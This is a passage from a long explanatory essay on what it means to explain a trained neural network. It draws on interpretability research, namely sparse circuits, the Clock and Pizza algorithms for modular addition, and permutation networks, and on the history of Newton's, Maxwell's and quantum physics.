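The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that when the stakes are high, people should use models that are interpretable to begin with instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. She complained that post-hoc methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing".

The fidelity figures support Rudin. TREPAN's heart disease tree disagreed with the network on about 6% of patients, so for those patients it explained a decision the network had not made. Even where the two agreed, they might have reached the same answer in different ways. Rudin's advice is easy to follow for a loan that depends on three numbers, since the lender can publish a short formula and use it. It is much harder to follow for language, where nobody knows how to write the formula.

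In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make transformers, the networks behind most language models, easier to understand. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each node had few connections.

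They then looked for circuits, the parts of the network that carry out particular tasks. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task while all the others were frozen at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. When they disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

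One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, the network computes a "detector", which is positive for both kinds of mark, and a "type", which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the type to the end of the text, where the type determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

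Another circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a list that may contain other lists. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and it did in both the full sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than high fidelity on a fixed set of inputs, because the researchers had not yet seen the failure when they predicted it.

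The method is still a long way from explaining a large language model. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think these models will probably never match the most capable ones. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be interpreted one by one, which was not true of ordinary models.

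Guide Labs has applied a different method to a larger model, Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used a program to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with them. They added a layer near the model's output in which the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and an unlabelled remainder. A developer can strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes.

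If the lender did the same, it would decide before training that node B should stand for something like "financial strain", and label past applications accordingly. People would choose the words, as they did in MYCIN, but the network would learn how to use them.

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and that the penalty for making a model interpretable does not grow with scale. These are the company's own results, and the comparison excludes the strongest models of 2026. The exact sum covers only the last step of the computation, so it doesn't show how earlier layers computed each concept's value, and the unlabelled remainder has no explanation in words.

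### Whether people can explain themselves any better

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has questioned whether AI should have to explain itself, since people can't explain how they do most things either. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argued that demanding more transparency from machines than from people is a double standard.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) puts people in the same category as the most complex networks, because a complete description of either would be too complicated to understand. Yet courts and companies routinely explain decisions by saying what someone believed and wanted. For example, a judge may give an offender a lenient sentence because she believes he is remorseful and she wants to rehabilitate him. People can assess that reason without knowing anything about her neurons.

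Zerilli thinks the same kind of explanation can work for machines. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people can predict a chess program's moves by treating it as an agent that knows the rules and wants to win. According to Zerilli, such an explanation is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, as long as the explanation matches the system's behaviour.

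The premise about people is plausible, since experiments on self-reports give it some support and the physicians in Clancey's group often couldn't justify rules they followed. But if human explanations are unreliable, that is a reason to check them, not to accept unreliable explanations from machines. Institutions already check human decisions through appeals, second opinions and comparisons with similar cases.

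The lender can also check a network in ways it can't check a loan officer's mind, such as by rerunning it on the same application with one figure changed. And since one network may decide every application, a single fault can affect all of them. So it is reasonable to ask for more from the network than from the officer.

Zerilli's argument is stronger when the applicant only wants to dispute the lender's reasons. If the lender says it treats high debt combined with missed payments as a sign of likely default, she can argue that this is unfair or that her payment record is wrong. A diagram of the nodes would not help her much. Insisting on one could also leave decisions with a loan officer who judges worse and explains no better.

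However, requiring an explanation to track the system's behaviour brings back the problem with fidelity. The explanation "The system believes that people who miss payments will default" fits 96 of the 100 applicants in the earlier example. But it would mislead the 40 who were refused, because each could have got the loan by paying off £2,000 of debt, without changing their payment record.

Explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals works well for a chess program, because people already know the rules and the goal, but less well for CLIP. Saying that CLIP "believed the apple was a phone" only restates the mistake, and would not have helped anyone predict the same mistake with other labels.

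## What did physics gain and lose when equations replaced verbal explanations?

Physicists have had to choose between explanations they could picture and laws that predicted measurements accurately. They argued about this choice when Newton published his law of gravity, when Maxwell turned Faraday's ideas about electricity and magnetism into equations, and when quantum mechanics left them without a picture of the atom.

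### Vortices and planets

In 1644 the French philosopher René Descartes published a physics in which bodies move only because other bodies push them. He supposed that fine matter fills all of space and swirls around the Sun in a vortex, which carries the planets along as an eddy carries leaves. Smeenk explains in *Cosmology and Physical Astronomy in Newton's General Scholium* that Descartes justified this account by the clarity of its principles and by how much it covered, including sunspots, stars of changing brightness and the formation of planets.

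Descartes could not use his vortex theory to predict where a planet would be on a given night, so astronomers had no figures from it to check against their observations. He thought neighbouring vortices affected one another, so he had no reason to expect the orbits to stay the same for long. Smith (2003), in *Was Descartes's Physics Mathematical?*, notes that this physics had no systematic procedure for producing equations, although Descartes's work on optics was mathematical.

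In the *General Scholium*, an essay he added to his main work in 1713, Isaac Newton argued that no vortex could satisfy two rules found by the astronomer Johannes Kepler. The first is that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The second is that a planet's period, the time it takes to go round, increases as its distance from the Sun to the power 3/2. To satisfy the first rule, the period of the swirling matter would have to increase as the square of its distance. Matter four times as far from the Sun would then take 16 times as long to go round, but under the second rule a planet at that distance takes only 8 times as long.

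Comets were another difficulty. Some orbit the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets, and a fluid dense enough to carry the planets should have slowed these comets.

### The Moon test

In *The Mathematical Principles* (1687), usually called the *Principia*, Newton argued that every body attracts every other. In modern notation, the force is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between their centres and G is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter.

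Newton used the Moon test to check whether the force that makes a stone fall also keeps the Moon in orbit. He took the Moon to be 60 Earth radii away, which makes its orbit 60 times the Earth's circumference. French surveyors had measured that circumference as 123,249,600 Paris feet (a Paris foot is about 32.5 centimetres). The Moon completes its orbit in 39,343 minutes, so it travels about 187,962 Paris feet in one minute.

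If nothing pulled on the Moon, it would continue in a straight line. Over a short time, the distance it falls away from that line towards the Earth is the square of the distance travelled, divided by the diameter of the orbit:

187,962² ÷ 2,353,893,969 ≈ 15.0 feet in one minute

The Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the Earth's surface is, so the force at the surface should be 60 × 60 = 3,600 times as strong as at the Moon. A stone at the surface should therefore fall 3,600 × 15 feet in a minute. The distance a body falls increases as the square of the time, so in one second, a sixtieth of a minute, the stone should fall 1/3,600 of that, or 15 feet. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had already worked out from the swing of a pendulum that bodies at Paris fall about 15.1 feet in the first second. In modern units, the Moon accelerates towards the Earth at about 0.0027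 metres per second squared, 1/3,600 of the 9.8 at the surface.

Newton also considered whether the force that keeps the Moon in orbit and ordinary gravity might be two separate forces of the same strength. Both would then act on a falling stone, and it would drop about 30 feet in the first second, which contradicts observation.

The published match was even closer than this, 15.093 feet against Huygens's 15.096, because Newton added a correction for the pull of the Sun. Ducheyne, in *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation*, cites Shinko Aoki's conclusion that Newton made mistakes in these finer calculations and had not verified the law as exactly as he believed. Newton had also picked the distance that suited him best from astronomers' slightly different values. But even without the correction, Huygens's figure falls within the range of error for any of the distances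 Newton listed.

The test could easily have failed. Sailors and geographers often assumed that a degree of latitude was 60 miles long, when it is about 69. Using 60 makes the Earth and the Moon's orbit both too small, and the predicted fall about 13% too short. Newton's law could be wrong by a definite amount, and he could look for the reason. Descartes's vortex theory could not be tested this way until Newton worked out its mathematics.

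### Objections that attraction was unintelligible

Huygens was one of the most able readers of the *Principia*. According to Ducheyne, the Moon test and the inverse-square law impressed him, but in 1690 he told the German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz that the idea of attraction was "absurd", because no mechanical principle could explain it. In Huygens's own theory, a fluid of tiny particles moves rapidly around the Earth. The particles tend to fly outwards, and push slower bodies towards the centre.

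Huygens kept Descartes's demand for explanation by contact, but his theory was precise enough that he also found a way to test it against Newton's. The astronomer Jean Richer had discovered that a pendulum that beats once a second must be shorter at Cayenne, near the equator, than at Paris. Huygens thought the Earth's rotation alone explained this, because it partly counteracts gravity, most strongly at the equator. On Newton's theory, the rotation also flattens the Earth, which changes the pull at the surface, so he predicted a larger difference between the equator and higher latitudes. Reliable measurements were hard to get, but in the eighteenth century they settled the matter in Newton's favour.

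Leibniz accepted much of Newton's mathematics too. *Universal Gravitation and the (Un)Intelligibility of Natural Philosophy*, an article on the dispute, describes Leibniz's principle of intelligibility, which requires a body's properties to follow from its nature in a way that people can understand. Size, shape and motion explain why one body moves another on contact, but nothing in the nature of matter seemed to explain why it would attract other matter across empty space. Leibniz called attraction "a miraculous thing" and accused Newton of bringing back the occult qualities of medieval philosophy.

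The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy* describes an occult quality as one that people can characterise only by its effects, though they claim it is distinct from those effects and from the body's basic properties. The standard joke was that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Nobody can calculate anything new from that power, but Newton could use the fall of a stone to calculate the motion of the Moon. Leibniz would be right to call gravity an occult quality if the word were only a name for whatever makes things fall.

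Leibniz also complained that Newton's followers had found no trace of attraction between ordinary objects. Newton answered that this attraction is too weak to notice, because an object pulls in proportion to its mass, which is tiny compared with the Earth's. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the pull between lead balls. Leibniz's demand that attraction be intelligible was harder to meet, because no measurement could show that it made sense.

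Newton replied to that demand in the *General Scholium*. He wrote that he had explained the motions of the planets and the tides by gravity but had not found the cause of gravity, and "I do not feign hypotheses". Ducheyne uses Newton's manuscripts to show what Newton meant. Newton distinguished the immediate cause of a phenomenon from the remote causes behind it. He used the analogy of a clock, which a person can understand by seeing how the wheels depend on one another, without knowing why the weight that drives them is heavy. If an explanation had to include the cause of every cause, nobody could explain anything without tracing it back to the first cause.

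This seems a good defence of the law as an explanation. An astronomer can use it to work out how the Moon would move if it were twice as far away or if the Earth had half its mass, the kind of question Woodward says an explanation must answer. Still, Newton took the remaining question seriously. He told the scholar Richard Bentley that it was "so great an absurdity" to suppose that matter could act on distant matter with nothing to convey the force. Ducheyne takes this to mean that matter can't do so by its own nature, and that Newton suspected some non-mechanical cause.

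Some readers felt that Newton's Principia left out the explanation. Smeenk reports that Pierre-Sylvain Régis complained in a review of the first edition that Newton had provided only a mechanics of the heavens and not a physics.

In the preface to the third part of the *Principia*, Newton explains that he first wrote that part in a popular style so that many people could read it. He then rewrote it as mathematical propositions, for readers who had mastered the principles in the earlier parts, to prevent disputes with people who could not set aside their old prejudices. In *What Did Mathematics Do to Physics?* (2001), the historian Yves Gingras argues that one of the main effects of mathematics on physics was to exclude some people from legitimately taking part in discussions of nature. The rewriting probably spared Newton some ill-informed objections, but readers who couldn't do the geometry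 could still have fair questions, such as whether a force can act across empty space.

### Faraday's lines of force

Michael Faraday had little formal education and used almost no mathematics, but in 1831 he found that moving a magnet in and out of a coil of wire produces an electric current. He pictured lines of force running through the space around a magnet or an electric charge, like the curves that iron filings form near a magnet. Most mathematicians who worked on electricity instead followed Newton's law of gravity and calculated forces that acted directly across a distance.

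Faraday's picture already contains the inverse-square law. Suppose a charge sends out 1,000 lines evenly in all directions. All of them cross a sphere of radius one metre centred on the charge, and then one of radius two metres, which has four times the area. So at twice the distance, the lines are a quarter as dense and the force is a quarter as strong.

In *On Faraday's Lines of Force* (1856), the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell turned this picture into mathematics by imagining a fluid that flows along the lines. The fluid's speed and direction at each point represented the strength and direction of the force. Maxwell did not claim that the fluid existed. He sent the paper to Faraday, who replied on 25 March 1857 that he had been "almost frightened" by the mathematics and then surprised that the subject "stood it so well".

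In a letter to Faraday of 21 June 1857, Benjamin Cheverton found Maxwell's fluid arbitrary and artificial, useful for calculation but not a hypothesis about what is really there. He also doubted that it could be applied to gravity, which depends on a body's mass and not on its surface.

In a letter to Faraday of 9 November 1857, Maxwell tried to apply Faraday's lines to gravity. He imagined that the Sun and each planet send out lines in proportion to their masses, and that the lines push instead of pull. As two bodies approach each other, the lines move out from between them and push from behind. The resulting force is proportional to the product of the masses and the inverse square of the distance, as in Newton's law. Maxwell told Faraday that this description and the one based on forces at a distance could differ in form and conception, but not in quantity or mechanical effect.

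But the two descriptions suggested different questions. If a force acts through the surrounding space, it is natural to ask how long it takes to cross it. Maxwell asked this about gravity in the same letter. Faraday had written in March that he hoped to measure the time of magnetic action, which he expected to be about as short as that of light. Someone who thought only of a formula with a distance in it would have had less reason to look for a delay.

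In his reply to Maxwell of 13 November 1857, Faraday asked whether a mathematician's conclusions could be put in common language "as fully, clearly, and definitely as in mathematical formulae". If so, mathematicians would do experimenters a great favour by "translating them out of their hieroglyphics". Faraday thought it must be possible, because Maxwell had always given him a clear idea of his conclusions. Maxwell's explanations did not give Faraday a full understanding of the steps, but he could think and work from them.

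### Maxwell's model and Maxwell's equations

Maxwell next tried a mechanical model. In *On Physical Lines of Force* (1861–62), he imagined space filled with tiny spinning cells whose axes lie along the magnetic lines of force. A spinning cell bulges at its middle and shortens along its axis, so a row of them pulls its ends together and pushes neighbouring rows away. This accounts for how magnetic lines seem to be under tension along their length and to repel one another sideways.

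Neighbouring cells that spin in the same direction would rub against each other, so Maxwell placed small round particles between them, like the idle wheels that engineers put between gears. A flow of these particles represented an electric current. He found this arrangement awkward and did not claim that it existed in nature.

The cells also had to be elastic, and an elastic material can carry waves. Maxwell calculated the speed of these waves from measurements that Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had made with electric charges and currents, without using light. He got about 310,700 kilometres per second. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light as about 314,900, a difference of just over 1%. Maxwell concluded that light consists of waves in the same medium that produces electricity and magnetism.

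In modern notation, the speed is 1/√(ε₀μ₀), where ε₀ and μ₀ are constants for the electric and magnetic behaviour of empty space. No verbal description of the cells could have shown that their waves travel at the speed of light. But without Faraday's idea that something happens in the space between charges, Maxwell would have had no medium in which to calculate a wave's speed.

In an 1865 paper, Maxwell kept the equations but dropped the cells and idle wheels of his earlier model. In his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873), he explained that the model had shown only that some mechanism could produce these effects, and that an infinite number of other mechanisms would do equally well. If so, the success of the calculation was no evidence for the idle wheels, because a false model could have led to the same correct equations.

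The *Treatise* still explained much in words, and Maxwell gave Faraday a large share of the credit. In the preface, he recalled deciding to read Faraday's research before any mathematics on the subject. He wrote that Faraday saw lines of force crossing all of space, where the mathematicians saw centres of force acting at a distance. Maxwell considered Faraday's method mathematical, though Faraday did not use the usual symbols. That seems fair, since counting lines through a surface is a kind of geometry.

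Heinrich Hertz confirmed Maxwell's theory in 1887–88 by using electric sparks to produce waves several metres long and reflecting them off a metal sheet. But he was not always sure what Maxwell's physical statements meant. Different passages of the *Treatise* seemed to him to rely on different ideas of electric charge, although the equations stayed the same. He therefore wrote in the introduction to *Electric Waves* that "Maxwell's theory is Maxwell's system of equations." He counted any theory that led to the same equations, and so to the same possible phenomena, as a version of Maxwell's.

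This let physicists who disagreed about the medium use the same theory. They could later give up the medium without changing the equations, as most did after Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905). However, Hertz's answer would not have helped Maxwell in 1856, when he was still trying to find the equations. It also does not address Cheverton's question about what is really there.

### The loss of a picture in quantum mechanics

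In the early 1920s many physicists thought of an atom as a miniature solar system, with electrons in orbit around a nucleus. This model worked well for hydrogen but failed for helium. In 1925 the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave up the orbits, which nobody could observe, and tried to build a theory only from measurable quantities, such as the frequency and brightness of the light that atoms emit. He developed the theory with Max Born and Pascual Jordan using tables of numbers called matrices, and it gave physicists no way to picture the atom.

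A few months later the Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger treated the electron as a wave. His equation was of a kind that physicists knew how to solve, and they could imagine the solutions as something like the vibrations of a drum. Both theories gave the same energies for hydrogen, −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. An electron that drops from the third level to the second therefore releases

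13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) ≈ 1.89 electronvolts

That is red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, which hydrogen does emit.

Schrödinger showed in 1926 that his wave mechanics and Heisenberg's matrix mechanics were mathematically equivalent. In the same paper, he admitted that the lack of anything to visualise in Heisenberg's theory had repelled him. Heisenberg told his friend Wolfgang Pauli that what Schrödinger wrote about visualisation was rubbish. Both theories gave the same energies, so the two men disagreed about what a physicist should want besides correct predictions.

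Schrödinger's wave picture failed as a literal description. The wave for one electron fits in ordinary space, but the wave for two electrons needs six dimensions, three for each, so nobody can picture it as a ripple in a room. In 1926 Born proposed that the wave instead gives the probability of finding the electron in a particular place, and physicists adopted this. The picture still helped with calculation, and Schrödinger's equation became more widely used than Heisenberg's matrix mechanics, partly because it was easier to work with.

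In 1927 Heisenberg showed why physicists had to abandon the idea that electrons follow orbits. According to his uncertainty principle, the uncertainty in a particle's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum (mass times velocity) is at least ħ/2, where ħ is a very small constant. To follow an orbit inside a hydrogen atom, a physicist would have to locate the electron to within about a tenth of the atom's width, or 10⁻¹¹ metres. The electron's speed would then be uncertain by at least 5,800 kilometres per second, more than twice its supposed orbital speed.

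In the same paper, Heisenberg gave a new definition of intuitive understanding. He wrote that physicists understand a theory intuitively when they can see its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and know that it contains no contradictions. By this definition, a theory could be intuitive without providing a picture of anything moving through space.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had proposed the orbits in 1913, thought physicists still needed ordinary language. He argued that an experiment is a situation in which people can tell others what they have done and learned, so they must describe the equipment and results in ordinary words and the terms of older physics, such as position and momentum. Some experiments call for a description in terms of waves and others in terms of particles, and Bohr held that physicists need both even though the two can't be combined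 into one picture. He was right at least that Schrödinger's equation does not specify which mark on a photographic plate counts as an electron's position, so somebody has to specify it in words.

Physicists still disagree about what the equation describes. In 1952 David Bohm proposed that particles always have definite positions and that the wave guides them. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. Both accounts reproduce the standard predictions, so physicists cannot use the usual experiments to choose between them.

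The disagreement has still led to new physics. In Bohm's theory, particles affect one another instantly at any distance, and John Bell wondered whether every such theory must have this feature. In 1964 he proved that certain correlations between distant measurements must stay below a limit if influences cannot travel faster than light, particles have properties that determine the results in advance, and experimenters can choose freely what to measure. Experiments since the 1970s have found correlations above that limit. Bell needed mathematics for the proof, but he found the question by taking Bohm's theory seriously, even though it added no new predictions.

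### What physicists came to accept as an explanation

Gingras argues that mathematics changed the meaning of "explanation" once physicists used it to study the causes of motion as well as to describe motion. For Descartes and Leibniz, explaining an orbit meant finding what pushed the planet. Later physicists were increasingly satisfied with deriving the orbit from a law. Gingras calls the 1920s debate about visualising quantum phenomena "strictly analogous" to the earlier debates about vortices and the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light.

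The comparison fits Heisenberg's attitude to orbits and Hertz's to Maxwell's medium. But vortices failed partly because they gave wrong results for planets and comets, whereas Bohm's and Everett's accounts agree with the evidence as well as the standard one does. Physicists who set these accounts aside are choosing what to ask of a theory, and Leibniz's followers could fairly object that nobody has shown that choice to be right.

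According to Ducheyne, the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating exactly. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as many moving molecules can see that squeezing it into a smaller space will make the molecules hit the walls more often, so the pressure will rise. This account of understanding does not depend on mechanisms, and it is close to Heisenberg's 1927 definition. De Regt later emphasised that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the particular scientist's skills and background knowledge.

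On this view, Newton's law could become intelligible as physicists used it. A physics student today sees at once that a more distant moon takes longer to orbit, and few students worry that nothing is pushing it. De Regt's criterion is compatible with Gingras's thesis because physicists could stop demanding a mechanism and still need a rough sense of what an equation implies, if only to choose which calculation to do and to notice when the answer is absurd.

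Ducheyne uses Huygens as a counterexample to de Regt and Dieks, who hold that scientists need both the right skills and a theory with qualities that make it intelligible to them. Huygens found attraction unintelligible, yet he could follow Newton's derivations, work out consequences and design a test to distinguish between the two theories. Ducheyne concludes that their condition is too strong. A defender might answer that Huygens met the criterion in practice and merely disliked the theory. But "intelligible" would then no longer mean what Huygens and Leibniz meant by it, and this change of meaning is Gingras's point.

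Faraday was in the opposite position. He found Maxwell's conclusions clear and could plan experiments with them, so he understood them in something like de Regt's sense. But he couldn't follow the derivations, so he could have discovered an error in Maxwell's algebra only if an experiment contradicted the conclusions.

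## What would a mathematical explanation of a trained network look like?

Unlike Newton and Maxwell, who had to discover their equations, anyone who studies a trained network has its equations from the start, because they are the program. In the loan network, for example, they are the formulas for A, B and the score. The equations give every output exactly, but researchers lack a shorter description that still predicts what the network does.

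Natural scientists look for mathematics that fits their observations, whereas people who study networks make observations to understand mathematics they already have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this "a peculiar reversal of the sciences". They connect understanding with compression. Someone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting position can reproduce a long record of its swings from very little information. But a short description must also be one that people can follow, because a zip file is shorter than the original document and no easier to understand.

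Such a description may not exist for every network. A network that had memorised random answers would contain no pattern to compress. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that people can understand the algorithms of networks that do well on new inputs, but they present this as a conjecture.

### Mathematics, physics or biology

Researchers disagree about whether explanations of a trained network are mathematical or causal. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that a trained network is a mathematical object, and that explanations of it are therefore not causal. The explanation of the lender's refusal would be the same whichever computer ran the network. Erasmus and colleagues had described the steps inside a mammogram classifier as causal processes. Buijsman accepts that causal processes take place on the chip, but thinks people who ask about a model want to know about the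 function it computes.

Buijsman drops the causes from Woodward's account of explanation but keeps most of the rest, so one can still ask what the score would have been if B had been zero. Without causes, it is difficult to say which quantity explains which, as with the flagpole and its shadow, because one can often work backwards from an output to an input, or even from a trained network to some of its training data. Buijsman answers that a program runs its steps in order, so a value in an early step can't depend on a value in a later one.

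This disagreement makes little difference to most research, since both sides would set B to zero and rerun the network. It matters when the hardware fails. If a faulty memory chip had changed B from 0 to 1, the network's equations would give an approval, and only the physical causes would explain the refusal.

Buijsman also points to mathematical explanations that need no details of the network, such as a theorem about fairness. Suppose 90% of applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60% in another. In both groups, the lender's network approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. It will then approve 74% of the first group and 56% of the second. The theorem explains why no lending model, however it is trained, can equalise the approval rates for these groups while keeping each of the other two rates the same in both, unless it approves people who would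 default as often as people who would repay.

Other researchers prefer a comparison with biology. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues compared research on circuits to the early use of microscopes to study cells. Biologists seldom expect one equation to cover everything. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues note in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that an explanation of a nerve impulse may combine models of ion channels, voltage and chemical signals, each covering only part of the process. If the same is true of networks, the best explanation of one may be a collection of partial models.

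Biological methods have their own limits. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running video games such as *Donkey Kong*. They disabled individual transistors and found some that were necessary for only one of the games. But such a transistor performs a simple operation that the other games happen not to need, so calling it the "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would explain nothing. Even with complete data and precise interventions, the methods didn't show how the processor worked.

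### Addition on a circle

The best-known mathematical explanation of a trained network concerns a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it keeps the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. A clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to add the others too. It had more than 200,000 parameters. They found that its score for each possible answer c is close to

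score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, p is 113, and Σ adds up one term for each value of k. The network used five values of k, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each has a weight αₖ. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p.

The formula is easier to check with p = 7. In this example, all the weights are 1 and the inputs are 5 and 4, whose sum, 9, leaves a remainder of 2.

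| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum of both | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding k = 2 widens the gap to 1.60, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right answer 1, so the network benefits from using several frequencies.

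Nanda and colleagues describe the calculation in three steps:

1. For each frequency, the network converts a and b into the cosines and sines of the angles 2πka/p and 2πkb/p. This places each number on a circle.
2. It combines them using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for sines. This adds the angles.
3. It compares the resulting angle with the angle for each possible answer.

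The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss, a measure of error, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing the other frequencies did no harm. When they removed the ten directions inside the network that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, the network did worse than guessing.

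The explanation also helped make sense of how the network learned. It got all its training pairs right early on, but did badly on new pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, when it suddenly improved. This pattern is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and found that the circular method developed gradually, long before the jump. The jump came when training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

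These tests are strong evidence for the formula, but it is still an approximation. A formula with one frequency fitted only 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main layer well. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues thought larger models would need automated methods.

### Other methods behind the same answers

Networks that give the same answers can use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They named Nanda's algorithm the Clock. In a transformer whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight, they found another algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

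The Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between a and b instead of adding their angles. For a given answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. The score at each frequency is then

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The new factor depends on how far apart a and b are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 1 + 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 all have the answer 2. The Clock gives that answer a score of 1 every time. The Pizza gives it scores of 1, 0.90 and 0.22, because numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the centre, where the slices meet. The network makes up for this by using several circles. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and all of them with six.

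When researchers reduced the network with fixed attention to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, although the network was not using that method. A fairly good fit is therefore weak evidence that a formula describes the right algorithm, unless researchers compare it with the fit of alternative formulas.

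Many of the networks used neither method in a clean form. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers, and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles closely enough to meet Zhong and colleagues' criterion. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more general method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, you can identify a number from 0 to 34 by its remainders after division by 5 and by 7, because several numbers share each remainder but only one has both. Similarly, in the table for p = 7, the answers with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at k = 1, and they are 2, 5 and 6 at k =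 2, so only 2 appears in both lists.

Both descriptions may be right, since they answer different questions. An engineer predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs to know whether it is a Clock or a Pizza, but someone looking for what all these networks have in common would prefer the more general account.

Whether researchers find a short description also depends on how they analyse the network. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that a network trained to multiply modulo p used every frequency equally, suggesting a much less compact method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) re-examined multiplication modulo 113 and found that the network had turned it into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

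For example, modulo 7 every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 4 × 5 = 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. If researchers order the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies matter. The earlier paper's measurements were sound, but the apparent complexity came from how it ordered the numbers.

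### Two accounts of the same network

The next dispute concerned networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 120. The network receives two shuffles and has to identify the one that matches their combined effect. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group.

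Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, a grid of numbers. They chose matrices for which multiplying two gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In their account, the network multiplies the matrices and compares the result with each possible answer.

Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. In their account, neurons test simpler facts, such as whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some position m, and the second moves the card in some position n to position 5. The combined shuffle therefore moves the card from position 1 to position 5 exactly when m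 and n are the same.

The neuron can test this by adding two numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value for n | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The values cancel only when m = n. The network turns negative sums into zero, so it needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect mismatches that give a negative sum. Five cards give 25 facts of this kind, which together identify the shuffle.

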